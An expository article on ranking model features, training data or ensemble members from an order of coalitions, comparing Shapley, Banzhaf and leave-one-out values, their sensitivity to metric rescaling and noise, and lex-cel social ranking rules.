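# Ranking a Model's Components, Training Data or Ensemble Members When Only the Order of Their Coalitions Is Known

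## From the performance of groups to the credit of their parts

Attribution in machine learning means dividing credit for a system's performance among its parts. The parts may be input features, such as the columns in a table of patient records. They may also be sources of training data, models that vote in an ensemble, attention heads (the units a language model uses to carry information from one word to another) or AI agents that work as a team. A *component* is any part to be credited. A *coalition* is a subset of the components evaluated together, with the others removed or replaced.

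Every attribution method faces the difficulty of giving credit to individual components for the performance of groups, or coalitions. The best-known methods, above all the Shapley value from game theory, compute a number for each component from the scores of many coalitions. They are *cardinal*, meaning that the sizes of the score differences matter. *Ordinal* methods use only which of two coalitions scores higher. Since about 2015, a small field called social ranking has studied how to turn an order of coalitions into an order of components. (The phrase "ordinal Shapley value" often means something else. *Data valuation* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2023), for example, uses it for data whose order of arrival changes the score.)

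### What it means to score a coalition

A *score function* v gives each coalition S its measured performance v(S). For training data, Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, train a model on the subset alone and measure its accuracy on held-out examples, which data valuation researchers call the subset's utility. For features, one can retrain the model on only the columns in S. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as a "feature selection game" in which the features are the players and the model's goodness of fit is the payoff. One can also keep the finished model and mask the missing columns, for instance by filling them with averages. An ensemble needs the least computation, since one only has to drop the absent members' votes and count the rest. To ablate an attention head, researchers overwrite its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. For a team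 of agents, they run the task again without the agent, or with a plain substitute in its place.

The choice of procedure can change how important a column appears. A retrained model can use a correlated column in place of the missing one, so the loss looks small. If the column is masked instead, the model can't adjust, and the same column may look vital. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same coalition can give different scores. Attribution methods calculate credit from v, so both the procedure and this randomness affect their results.

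If components never interacted, v(S) would be a sum of separate amounts, one for each component in S, and running a component alone would be enough to measure its amount. When they do interact, solo scores can give too little or too much credit. Suppose two independent yes/no features are each a fair coin flip, and the label is "yes" exactly when they differ. Either feature alone predicts the label no better than guessing, but together they predict it perfectly, so solo scores give neither feature any credit. If a table instead holds two copies of one useful column, each copy alone earns the full score, so solo scores credit the same information twice. Removing either copy leaves the score unchanged, so measuring the loss from each removal gives that information no credit at all. Real data contain many near-duplicates, and Wang and Jia point out that a data point loses value when similar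 points join the training set.

So one has to look at many coalitions. With n components there are 2ⁿ of them, which is 1,024 for ten components and more than a million for twenty.

### Marginal contributions, and how to average them

The *marginal contribution* of component i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in score when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Each component has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the other components. The three cardinal methods most relevant here differ only in how they average these contributions.

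*Leave-one-out* uses a single one, the contribution to the coalition of everybody else. Writing N for the full set of components:

Leave-one-out(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

This takes only n + 1 evaluations, which explains much of its appeal.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, uses all of them. With s for the number of components in S, and the sum running over every coalition S that lacks i:

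Shapley(i) = Σ [ s! (n − 1 − s)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials come from counting the orders in which the components can join one at a time. The Shapley value of i is the average change in the score when i joins, taken over all n! orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of those orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Each coalition size therefore receives the same total weight, 1/n, divided equally among the coalitions of that size.

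The *Banzhaf value*, which comes from John Banzhaf's work on voting power in the 1960s, gives every coalition the same weight instead:

Banzhaf(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Banzhaf value puts most of its weight on middle-sized coalitions because most coalitions are of middling size. With eleven components, each component can join 1,024 coalitions of the other ten. Of these, 252 have five members, so coalitions of size five get about 25% of the Banzhaf weight, while the empty coalition gets about 0.1%. The Shapley value gives each of those sizes about 9%.

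All three are *semivalues*, weighted averages of marginal contributions in which the weight of a coalition depends only on its size. For three components the weights are:

| Size of the coalition that i joins | Number of such coalitions | Shapley weight on each | Banzhaf weight on each | Leave-one-out weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |

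### Three features, two opposite orders

How much the weights matter is easy to see in a small case from Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby (2025), in *Social Ranking for Feature Selection*, who adapted it from an example by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021). A model has three features, and the scores are as follows, with 12 short for the coalition of features 1 and 2:

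v(123) = v(12) = v(13) = 10

v(23) = v(2) = v(3) = 7

v(1) = v(∅) = 0

Features 2 and 3 duplicate each other, because adding one to the other changes nothing. Feature 1 is useless on its own, but no coalition reaches 10 without it.

Feature 1 adds 0 to the empty coalition, 3 to feature 2, 3 to feature 3, and 3 to the pair 23. With the Shapley weights from the table:

Shapley(1) = (1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 3) + (1/6 × 3) + (1/3 × 3) = 2

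Feature 2 adds 7 to the empty coalition, 10 to feature 1, and nothing to feature 3 or to the pair 13:

Shapley(2) = (1/3 × 7) + (1/6 × 10) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/3 × 0) = 4

Feature 3 is interchangeable with feature 2, so it also gets 4. The three Shapley values add up to 10, the score of the full set, as they always do when the empty coalition scores zero. The Banzhaf values are 2.25, 4.25 and 4.25, which give the same order but add up to 10.75.

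Leave-one-out gives 10 − 7 = 3 for feature 1 and 10 − 10 = 0 for each of the others. This reverses the order given by the Shapley values (2, 4, 4), which rank feature 1 last.

Gourvès and colleagues argue that feature 1 should rank first. The smallest sets that reach the best score, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, both contain it. Someone who keeps the two features with the highest Shapley values gets {2, 3}, which scores 7, although another pair scores 10. Fryer and colleagues built their counterexamples to show this kind of problem and warn against using Shapley values to select features.

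But the Shapley order has some justification. If there is room for only one feature, 2 or 3 is the right choice, with a score of 7 against 0. The duplication doesn't cause this order either. If features 2 and 3 are merged into a single component, the Shapley values become 1.5 for feature 1 and 8.5 for the merged component, because the information that 2 and 3 share accounts for most of the score. Leave-one-out can also mislead here, since an engineer who discards every feature with a leave-one-out value of zero keeps only feature 1 and gets a score of 0. Which order is better depends on how it will be used.

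### Keeping only the order of the coalitions

People often use attribution values only to sort. Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman, in *Feature Importance* (2023), ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and observe that users informally take a larger value to mean a more important variable. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) relays the same complaint in more detail, explaining that the magnitude doesn't correspond to anything tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance. Wang and Jia note that in data valuation, someone looking for bad training examples ranks the examples by value and discards the lowest. Multiplying all the values by a positive constant wouldn't change which examples are discarded. If only the order of the attribution values matters, it is reasonable to ask how well it can be recovered from only the order of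 the coalitions' performance.

That input is a *coalitional ranking*: the coalitions from best to worst, with ties allowed and no magnitudes. It has to be complete, meaning that any two coalitions are comparable, and transitive, meaning that if S is at least as good as T, and T at least as good as U, then S is at least as good as U. Coalitions that tie at the same place form an *equivalence class*. The three-feature example has three classes:

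{123, 12, 13} ≻ {23, 2, 3} ≻ {1, ∅}

The ranking does not preserve the scores 10, 7 and 0. Scores of 10, 9.9 and 0 would have produced the same ranking, and so would 10, 0.1 and 0. The scores in the example are also *monotone*, meaning that adding a component never lowers the score. Fritz and Moretti (2026), in *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings*, similarly define a ranking as monotone if every coalition ranks at least as high as each of its subsets. Measured performance is often not monotone, since a noisy feature or a mislabelled batch of data can make a model worse.

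A *social ranking rule* takes a coalitional ranking and compares every pair of components. (In the literature, the rule is called a "social ranking solution" and the coalitional ranking is often called a "power relation".) Such a rule has to discard much of the information in the coalitional ranking. Three components have eight coalitions, counting the empty one. If ties are allowed, there are 545,835 ways to rank the coalitions, according to the guide to the R package socialranking, but only 13 ways to rank the components.

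*Social Ranking Problems at the Interplay between Social Choice Theory and Coalitional Games* (2023), a review of the field, describes two very simple rules. One looks only at components on their own, and in the example it puts 2 and 3 above 1 because 7 is higher than 0. The other looks only at the coalitions with a single component missing and ranks a component higher the worse the others do without it, which puts 1 above 2 and 3. So the conflict between Shapley and leave-one-out remains when only the order of the coalitions is known, and a social ranking rule still has to settle how much each coalition counts. Some rules count how often a component appears in the best classes, and others count the swaps or additions that improve a coalition.

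### Where the problem came from

Moretti (2015) first posed this problem in *An axiomatic approach to social ranking under coalitional power relations*, starting from the Italian election of February 2013. The centre-left alliance won a clear majority in the Chamber of Deputies, but no one won a majority in the Senate, where the centre-left needed either the centre-right or the Five Star Movement to govern. Game theorists usually measure political power from a list of which coalitions win and which lose. In this case the centre-left was clearly the strongest, but there was no unambiguous way to say by how much. Moretti therefore took as given only a ranking of all coalitions and asked what ranking of the players should follow from it. The definition allowed the players' ranking to contain cycles, with player 1 ahead of 2, 2 ahead of 3, and 3 ahead of 1.

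Moretti and Öztürk (2017), in *Some Axiomatic and Algorithmic Perspectives on the Social Ranking Problem*, ruled cycles out by definition and turned the question into a general one about any set of items. Later authors tend to date the subject from this paper; Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti (2026), in *Consistencies in Social Ranking*, credit it with the notion of a social ranking solution. Its opening example is a manager who has ranked every possible team of three employees, from best to worst:

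123, 3, 13, 23, 2, 12, 1, nobody

Employee 3 belongs to each of the four best teams and looks like the strongest of the three. Employees 1 and 2 are much harder to rank. Employee 2 does better alone than 1 does, but the team of 1 and 3 does better than the team of 2 and 3. To choose which of them to promote, somebody has to decide how to weigh those two comparisons.

The reverse problem, which is older, is to rank sets of items given a ranking of the single items. Economists call this ranking sets of objects, or order lifting. For example, one might want to infer a voter's ranking of whole committees from their ranking of candidates. Ravier, Konieczny and colleagues, in *From order lifting to social ranking*, tested whether the two problems are inverses. They used three social ranking rules and several lifting methods, such as comparing sets first by their worst item and then by their best.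 When they lifted a ranking of items to sets and then applied a social ranking rule, they nearly always got the original ranking back; the exception was one rule combined with one method that adds up points. In the other direction, no lifting method can always recover a coalitional ranking from the ranking of its components. For three components, this follows from the counts above, since there are only 13 possible rankings of the components but 545,835 of their coalitions. Ravier and colleagues add that their lifting methods judge a set by the ranks of its members and so cannot account for how the members interact.

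### When an order is all there is

When a classifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is known, it can be used directly, but other settings provide no such number. A person or a language model asked which of two answers is better gives only a preference, not a measure of how much better. If one answer came from a team of five agents and the other from the same team with one agent missing, that preference compares two coalitions. So does the choice of a person who tries two complete systems side by side and picks one.

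Sometimes the data are numbers whose spacing is arbitrary. When a grader scores essays from 1 to 5, the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. The 2023 review gives a political example, modelled on the Dutch parliament, where a bill has to pass one house before it can go to the other. A coalition of parties gets a 2 if it has a majority in both houses, a 1 if it has a majority in the first house only, and a 0 otherwise. The codes 0, 1 and 50 would describe the situation equally well. A Shapley value calculated from such codes depends on which ones the analyst picks, and changing the codes can even change the order of the components.

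Suzuki (2026), in *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals*, presents the ordinal approach as a way to include qualitative criteria that are hard to put on a cardinal scale. Suzuki considers researchers whose joint work is ranked separately for economics, mathematics and teaching. Suzuki and colleagues mention a football club that has ranked some line-ups by their results in the national league and others by their results abroad. The order is clear within each competition, but there may be no common standard for comparing line-ups across the two.

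With ordinal data, researchers must turn the preferences they collect into a coalitional ranking before they can apply most social ranking rules. Judges may prefer output A to B, B to C and C to A, and with twenty components they will see only a small fraction of the roughly one million coalitions. Researchers therefore have to resolve the cycles and decide how to treat the coalitions that nobody compared.

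## When Shapley-style rankings change although the order of coalitions does not

Scores with real magnitudes can cause the same trouble as arbitrary codes. If someone re-expresses them on another scale, the Shapley value may put the components in a different order, even though every coalition keeps its place. The example with three features is enough to show how. Its scores were 10, 7 and 0. Replace the 7 with any number x between 0 and 10:

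v(123) = v(12) = v(13) = 10

v(23) = v(2) = v(3) = x

v(1) = v(∅) = 0

The coalitional ranking is the same for every such x. Feature 1 adds nothing to the empty coalition and 10 − x to each of the other three coalitions it can join. Feature 2 adds x to the empty coalition, 10 to feature 1, and nothing otherwise. With the Shapley weights for three components:

Shapley(1) = (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3) × (10 − x) = 2(10 − x)/3

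Shapley(2) = x/3 + 10/6 = (x + 5)/3

Shapley(1) − Shapley(2) = 5 − x

Feature 1 therefore ranks first when x is below 5 and last when x is above 5. At exactly 5 all three features tie.

Squaring the original scores is enough to change the ranking. It turns 10, 7 and 0 into 100, 49 and 0, or 10, 4.9 and 0 after dividing by ten. The Shapley values go from 2, 4 and 4 to 3.4, 3.3 and 3.3, so feature 1 moves from last to first.

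Squares and square roots are common in practice. Suppose the models in the three classes predict house prices with root mean squared errors (RMSE) of 2, 5 and 7, and the score is the negative error, so that higher is better. Feature 1 comes first whenever the middle score is below the midpoint of the other two. Here −5 is below −4.5, so feature 1 leads. If an analyst instead reports the mean squared error (MSE) of the same models on the same test data, the scores are −4, −25 and −49. The middle score is now above the midpoint of −26.5, so features 2 and 3 lead.

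Adding a constant to all scores does not change the Shapley values, and multiplying all scores by a positive constant multiplies the values by the same constant, so neither changes the ranking. Only a rescaling that stretches some gaps between scores more than others can do that. A score function with just two values, such as pass and fail, has only one gap, so no increasing rescaling can change its Shapley or Banzhaf ranking, as Doignon, Moretti and Öztürk (2022) proved in *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games*.

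Whether the flip is a defect depends on what the scores mean. If they are profits in thousands of dollars, x is a fact about the world, and the ranking ought to respond to it. At x = 9.9, feature 2 alone earns nearly the maximum profit, while at x = 0.1 it earns almost nothing without feature 1. The flip is arbitrary only if nothing about the task favours one scale over another. This is often true of prediction error, since the model with the lowest MSE also has the lowest RMSE.

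### Comparing two components directly

A short calculation shows where the sensitivity comes from, and it works for every semivalue. Take two components i and j, and let S run over the coalitions that contain neither. Write s for the size of S and w_s for the weight that the semivalue gives to each coalition of that size. Component i can join S itself, or it can join S after j has joined:

semivalue(i) = Σ { w_s × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + w_(s+1) × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] }

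The expression for j is the same with i and j exchanged. When one subtracts it, v(S) and v(S ∪ {i, j}) cancel, which leaves:

semivalue(i) − semivalue(j) = Σ (w_s + w_(s+1)) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})]

Lucchetti, Moretti and Patrone (2013) derived this formula in *Ranking sets of interacting objects via semivalues*, and Wang and Jia use a version of it for training data. Which of the two components ranks higher depends only on how a coalition's value changes when i takes j's place, so coalitions with both components, or with neither, have no influence. The combined weights always add up to 1, so the difference is a weighted average of the effects of these swaps.

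For the Shapley value, the combined weight is s!(n − 2 − s)!/(n − 1)!, so the weights for each size of S add up to the same total. For the Banzhaf value, it is 1/2ⁿ⁻² for every S. With three components, both formulas give a weight of 1/2 to the swap between two components alone and 1/2 to the same swap with the third present. The Shapley and Banzhaf values therefore always rank three components in the same order, and both rankings flip at x = 5.

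An example from Doignon and colleagues shows how much rescaling the scores can change a Shapley-style ranking. The two rows of scores below put the eight coalitions of a, b and c in the same order.

| Coalition | abc | ab | ac | bc | c | b | a | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scores | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second scores | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With the first scores, the Banzhaf values of a, b and c are 3.75, 3.25 and 2.75. With the second scores, they are 2.75, 3.25 and 3.75, which reverses the ranking.

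Leave-one-out ranks a first, b second and c third in both rows. Its combined weight is zero for every S except the coalition of everybody other than i and j, so the formula shrinks to a single comparison:

Leave-one-out(i) − Leave-one-out(j) = v(N without j) − v(N without i)

Leave-one-out ranks two components by the difference between the model's score without one and its score without the other. An increasing rescaling of the scores can change the size of this difference but not its sign, so the ranking depends only on the order of the coalitions. With three or more components, only one other semivalue has this property for every score function. It puts all its weight on the empty coalition and so ranks components by their solo scores. When a semivalue gives weight to two or more swaps of one component for another, a gain in one swap can offset a loss in another, and the balance depends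 on the scale of the scores.

### A test for orders that no rescaling can change

For some pairs of components, replacing j with i never lowers the score of any coalition. Every term in the formula is then zero or positive, so i ranks at least as high as j on every scale. This condition is stricter than necessary, and cutting the scores into steps gives an exact test.

List the distinct scores from lowest to highest as t₁, t₂, …, t_m. Any coalition's score is t₁ plus all the gaps it has climbed. A coalition that scores t₃, for instance, has climbed the gap from t₁ to t₂ and the gap from t₂ to t₃. If one writes every score in the difference formula this way and collects the terms by gap, the result is:

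semivalue(i) − semivalue(j) = Σ (t_k − t_(k−1)) × D_k, for k from 2 to m

Here D_k compares how often the two components' coalitions reach the threshold t_k. It is the sum of the combined weights of every S for which S ∪ {i} scores at least t_k, minus the same sum for S ∪ {j}.

Doignon and colleagues prove, for semivalues with positive weights, that i ranks at least as high as j under every increasing rescaling exactly when every D_k is zero or positive, meaning that the weighted count for i is at least the weighted count for j at every threshold. An increasing rescaling can make the gaps any positive numbers, but it can't change the D_k, because they depend only on which coalitions reach which class. If no D_k is negative, i therefore can't fall below j. If any D_k is negative, a rescaling can widen the corresponding gap until that term outweighs all the others and i falls below j.

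In the three-feature example, feature 1's coalitions {1} and {1, 3} are compared with feature 2's {2} and {2, 3}, each with a weight of 1/2. At the top threshold, only {1, 3} qualifies, so D = 1/2. At the middle threshold, both of feature 2's coalitions qualify but still only one of feature 1's, so D = −1/2. The top gap is 10 − x and the gap below it is x. Multiplying each D by its gap and adding the results gives (10 − x)/2 − x/2, which is 5 − x again. Since the two D's have opposite signs, rescaling can reverse any Shapley or Banzhaf ranking of features 1 and 2.

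The test is simpler for the Banzhaf value because all the weights are equal. Suppose we sort the scores of i's coalitions and those of j's coalitions from highest to lowest. If i's list is at least as high as j's in every place and higher in at least one, i stays ahead of j under any change of scores that preserves the order of coalitions.

Lucchetti and colleagues motivate this kind of requirement with the example of a dinner guest who must choose a bottle of wine without knowing the main course. The bottle stands for the component, and the unknown main course for the coalition it will join. The guest can rank every combination of food and wine, but nobody knows how much risk the guest would accept. A choice is safe only if it is best on average for every numerical scale that agrees with the guest's ranking.

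If there were no ties and every order of coalitions were equally likely, the Banzhaf order of two given components would be safe with probability 2/(2ⁿ⁻² + 1). This is two thirds for three components, 40% for four and less than 1% for ten. Real scores are not random, and a component that helps almost everywhere will pass the test against one that does almost nothing. Still, the formula suggests that the order of closely matched components will often depend on the scale. Running the test exactly also takes many scores, since 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions contain exactly one of the two components, which is more than half a million when n is 20.

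### Three defensible choices, measured on real data

The theory does not establish how much this matters with the metrics people use. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, measured it on three classification and two regression tasks. They varied choices that can alter the values of individual data points without changing the model trained on the full dataset.

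One such choice is how to score very small coalitions. Ordinary least squares with 100 input columns has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records, yet the Shapley value requires a score for those coalitions too. An analyst could switch to a regularised model for them, or give them the score of an untrained model. Diehl and Wilson point out that the widely used software package OpenDataVal ignores coalitions with fewer than five data points by default, whatever the task. In their experiments, they varied the cut-off up to a tenth of the dataset and gave every coalition below it the score of an untrained model.

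For the regression tasks, they also switched between MSE and RMSE. For the classification tasks, they varied how heavily false alarms counted relative to correct detections. Their score was the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate, and the multiple ranged from 1 to 1.5.

Payouts here are Shapley values scaled so that the average data point receives one unit. In the credit data, the choice of cut-off for small coalitions could raise the median data point's payout by about 5 units, and some payouts by as much as 15. The choice also changed the ranks. If an engineer discards the lowest-valued 10% of the data, between 2% and 5% of all data points are dropped under one cut-off and kept under another, which is equal to between a fifth and a half of the number discarded.

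The Banzhaf ranks changed much less than the Shapley ranks when the treatment of small coalitions changed, as one would expect, since the Banzhaf value puts so little weight on those coalitions. When the metric changed from MSE to RMSE or the cost ratio changed, the two sets of ranks moved about equally.

A dishonest valuator could also exploit these choices by looking for the cut-off or cost ratio that pays favoured contributors most. Diehl and Wilson show that this search takes little computation, because the valuator can store and reuse the average scores for each coalition size. Trying another cut-off then takes only arithmetic and no new training. When they picked random groups containing a tenth of the data, a suitable choice also raised the total payout of whole groups.

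Of the three choices, only the switch from MSE to RMSE is a rescaling. Changing the cut-off creates new ties, because coalitions that used to have different scores all receive the untrained model's score. Changing the cost ratio can reverse the order of two models. Suppose one model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%, and another has 60% and 25%. The first scores higher with a multiple of 1 (0.40 against 0.35), but the second scores higher with a multiple of 1.5 (0.225 against 0.20). The regression results are evidence of what an ordinal method would fix, but the large payout differences in the credit data are not, because they come from the treatment of small coalitions.

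### Metrics that disagree about which model is better

Accuracy and F1, two common measures for classifiers, can also rank models differently, so F1 is not a rescaling of accuracy. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) with recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags). If 5 of 100 patients are ill, a model that flags nobody has an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of 0. A model that flags 15 patients, including all 5 who are ill, has a lower accuracy of 90% but a higher F1 of 0.5.

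In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) calculated data values under both metrics for eight public datasets, using 100 training points from each. They kept the learning algorithm, test data and sampled coalitions fixed so that only the metric differed. They compared the two rankings using the Kendall correlation, which is 1 if every pair of data points is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

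| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

For the credit data, a Shapley correlation of −0.47 means that nearly three quarters of the pairs of points changed order. The ten most valuable points under each metric had fewer than two in common on average with the Shapley value, but more than nine with the Banzhaf value.

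To measure this sensitivity more generally, Tamine and colleagues represent it geometrically. Each data point's two coordinates are its semivalues under two basic scores. For classifiers, these scores are the share of test cases that the model correctly flags as positive and the share it flags as positive at all. Any weighted sum of the two scores corresponds to a direction in the plane, and the ranking is the order of the data points along that direction. Changing the weights rotates this direction, and two points swap places in the ranking when the direction becomes perpendicular to the line between them.

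Their robustness measure, R_p, is the average angle one can turn before p pairs have swapped, divided by the largest possible average, 45 degrees. It reaches 1 if all the data points lie on one line. With 100 points there are 4,950 pairs, so p = 500 is about a tenth of them. On the credit data, R₅₀₀ was 0.084 for the Shapley value and 0.82 for the Banzhaf value, which correspond to average angles of about 4 and 37 degrees. The Banzhaf value had the higher R₅₀₀ on all eight datasets. Tamine and colleagues attribute the gap to the weights. On the Titanic data, the two basic scores agreed most about a point's contribution to middle-sized coalitions, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight.

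The Banzhaf value is steadier than the Shapley value under some changes of metric, but not all. The geometry covers F1 only through an approximation, because F1 is a ratio and not a weighted sum, and it does not cover log-loss, which scores a model's predicted probabilities. When Tamine and colleagues compared accuracy with log-loss, the Banzhaf correlations were mostly near zero. On one dataset, CPU, the Banzhaf correlation was −0.53 and the Shapley correlation was 0.55.

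### Random training noise

Even when the metric is fixed, scores vary from run to run because training is random. In 2022, Wang and Jia studied how this affects data values. They took 20 images from CIFAR10, a standard image collection, mislabeled 5 of them, and calculated the values five times with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf, so the first two methods gave almost unrelated rankings each time. Although no rescaling can change the leave-one-out ranking, noise affected it most because each data point's value depends on the difference between just two noisy scores.

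Wang and Jia explain the result with what they call a *safety margin*. Suppose that, at every coalition size, putting i in j's place raises the score by at least τ on average. The safety margin is the smallest change to the scores that can reverse the ranking of some such pair. They measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 2ⁿ scores.

They proved that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues, 2^(n/2 − 1) times that of leave-one-out. For ten data points, the Banzhaf value's margin is 16 times that of leave-one-out and the Shapley value's is about 5.8 times. For a hundred, the multiples are more than 500 trillion and about 70. The Banzhaf value has the largest margin because noise does the most damage in the coalitions with the most weight, and the Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight.

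These ratios depend on how one measures the noise. If each score can be wrong by at most ε, all semivalues have the same guarantee. The combined weights in the difference formula add up to 1, so such errors can change the average effect of the swaps by at most 2ε, and the order stays the same as long as ε is less than τ/2. The Banzhaf value has an advantage when the noise varies independently from one coalition to the next, because an even average over many coalitions cancels more of that noise, but averaging doesn't cancel an error that consistently favours the same component.

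A stable ranking isn't necessarily more useful. Wang and Jia also tested how well the methods find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets. The Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight of them and worse on four, with one tie. One of the four was the fraud dataset, where the Banzhaf value had an F1 of 0.47 and the Shapley value had 0.65.

Later work has extended the comparison to other kinds of noise. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives a method for calculating exact Banzhaf values for classifiers that label a new case by a vote of the most similar training examples. In one demonstration, adding irrelevant data left the original points' Banzhaf values unchanged and gave the new points values of zero, while the original points' total Shapley value fell by more than 25%. This robustness to useless data is different from robustness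 to random scores. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) concludes more broadly from this research that a data value always depends on both a score function and a choice of weights.

### Which of these problems ordinal data remove

An ordinal method uses only the coalitional ranking, so a change can affect its result only by reordering the coalitions or by creating or breaking ties.

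| What changes | Can the order of coalitions change? | Do ordinal data remove the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The scale of one metric, such as MSE to RMSE | No | Yes |
| Random noise in training | Yes, most easily between close scores | In part |
| The metric, such as accuracy to F1, or the cost ratio | Yes | No |
| The treatment of small coalitions | Yes | No |
| The learning algorithm, the removal method or the test set | Yes | No |

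Noise too small to change the order of any two coalitions doesn't affect an ordinal method, but it shifts Shapley values slightly. When two coalitions are almost tied, however, a tiny error can reverse their order, and an ordinal method can't take into account how small the difference was.

The choice of learning algorithm also affects the rankings, though generally less than the choice of metric. Tamine and colleagues kept accuracy as the metric and compared data values from logistic regression with those from a small neural network. Across four datasets, the average rank correlations were between 0.62 and 0.82 for the Shapley value and between 0.67 and 0.93 for the Banzhaf value. Using only ordinal data does not remove these differences, because which of two training sets gives higher accuracy can depend on the algorithm.

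Changing how a component is removed can also reorder coalitions. If a table holds two copies of a useful column, retraining the model without one copy leaves that coalition tied with the full set, but masking the copy instead may drop the coalition to a lower class. Each prediction in a test set of 50 cases is worth two percentage points of accuracy, so a different draw of 50 cases can easily reverse two coalitions with similar scores.

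Switching from MSE to RMSE after averaging over training runs keeps the order of coalitions, but switching before averaging can change it. Suppose one coalition has MSEs of 1 and 49 in two training runs, and another has 16 and 25. By average MSE the second coalition is better, with 20.5 against 25. By average RMSE the first is better, with 4 against 4.5. Anyone who ranks coalitions from repeated runs therefore has to choose the scale before averaging.

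## Rules that reward membership of the best coalitions

Once the coalitions are in order, one still needs a rule to turn their order into an order of components. *Lexicographic excellence*, or *lex-cel*, favours components that belong to many of the best coalitions. The rule comes from Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti (2017), in *Ranking objects from a preference relation over their subsets*, where the running example is a head of department who has to rank professors by the output of the research groups they have worked in. It takes three steps:

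1. Sort the coalitions into equivalence classes, best class first.
2. For each component, count how many coalitions in each class contain it.
3. Compare two components' counts from the top class down. At the first class where the counts differ, the component with the higher count ranks higher. If the counts never differ, the two components tie.

For the three-feature example, the counts are:

| Equivalence class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
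|---|---|---|---|
| {123, 12, 13} | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| {23, 2, 3} | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, ∅} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The columns, read from top to bottom, give the vectors (3, 0, 1) for feature 1 and (2, 2, 0) for features 2 and 3. Feature 1 ranks first because its count in the top class is 3, while the other two features each have 2 and tie overall. Gourvès and colleagues argue for this order, which is the reverse of the Shapley order for the original scores. Replacing the middle score of 7 with any other number between 0 and 10 changes none of the counts.

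Under lex-cel, one extra membership of the top class outweighs thousands of memberships in lower classes, just as one more gold medal outweighs any number of silvers in many Olympic medal tables.

The manager who ranked every possible team from three employees (123, 3, 13, 23, 2, 12, 1, nobody) also gets a ranking of the employees without ties. No teams are tied, so every class holds one team and every count is 0 or 1. The best team contains all three employees and the second-best is employee 3 alone, so employee 3 comes first. The third-best team, 13, contains employee 1 but not employee 2, so the final order is 3, 1, 2. Employee 2 alone ranks above employee 1 alone, but this doesn't affect the result because the comparison between them ends at the third team.

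A coalition that contains both components adds one to both counts, so only coalitions with exactly one of the two can separate them. The same was true of semivalues. But it isn't enough to know which swaps of j for i improve a coalition. Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti (2024), in *Desirability and social rankings*, give two rankings of the relevant coalitions of i, j and a third component k:

ik ≻ jk ≻ j ≻ i

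j ≻ i ≻ ik ≻ jk

In both cases, i does better than j when joined with k, and j does better than i when each is alone. Yet lex-cel ranks i first in the upper case and j first in the lower one, because the best of the four coalitions differs between the two. Bernardi and colleagues stated in 2017 that lex-cel depends only on the outcomes of swapping i for j, but this example disproves that.

### Variants of lex-cel

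*Dual lex-cel*, also from Bernardi and colleagues, starts from the worst class and ranks a component higher the fewer coalitions it has there. If two components tie, it compares them in the next class up. In the three-feature example, feature 1 comes last because it has one coalition in the worst class and the others have none. The rule ranks the manager's employees 3, 2, 1. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the head of department use lex-cel if government research funding pays for outstanding groups, and dual lex-cel if it penalises departments for weak ones.

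The threshold formula for semivalues connects lex-cel and dual lex-cel to the Banzhaf value. For the Banzhaf value, the formula compares how many of i's and j's coalitions lie above each gap between successive scores. Suppose the scale is stretched until every gap is more than 2ⁿ⁻² times the sum of the gaps below it. Then whichever of i and j has more coalitions above the highest gap where their counts differ has the larger Banzhaf value, which is exactly the lex-cel comparison. Stretching the lowest gaps in the same way instead gives dual lex-cel.

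Lex-cel is therefore independent of the scale of the scores only in the sense that it always gives the Banzhaf order for one extreme scale. In the three-feature example, that scale puts x close to 0, which ranks feature 1 first, while dual lex-cel corresponds to an x close to 10. If lex-cel and dual lex-cel rank two components in opposite orders, the Banzhaf order of those two depends on the scale. It may still depend on the scale when the rules agree, because a large score gap in the middle of the coalition ranking can favour the component that both rules rank lower.

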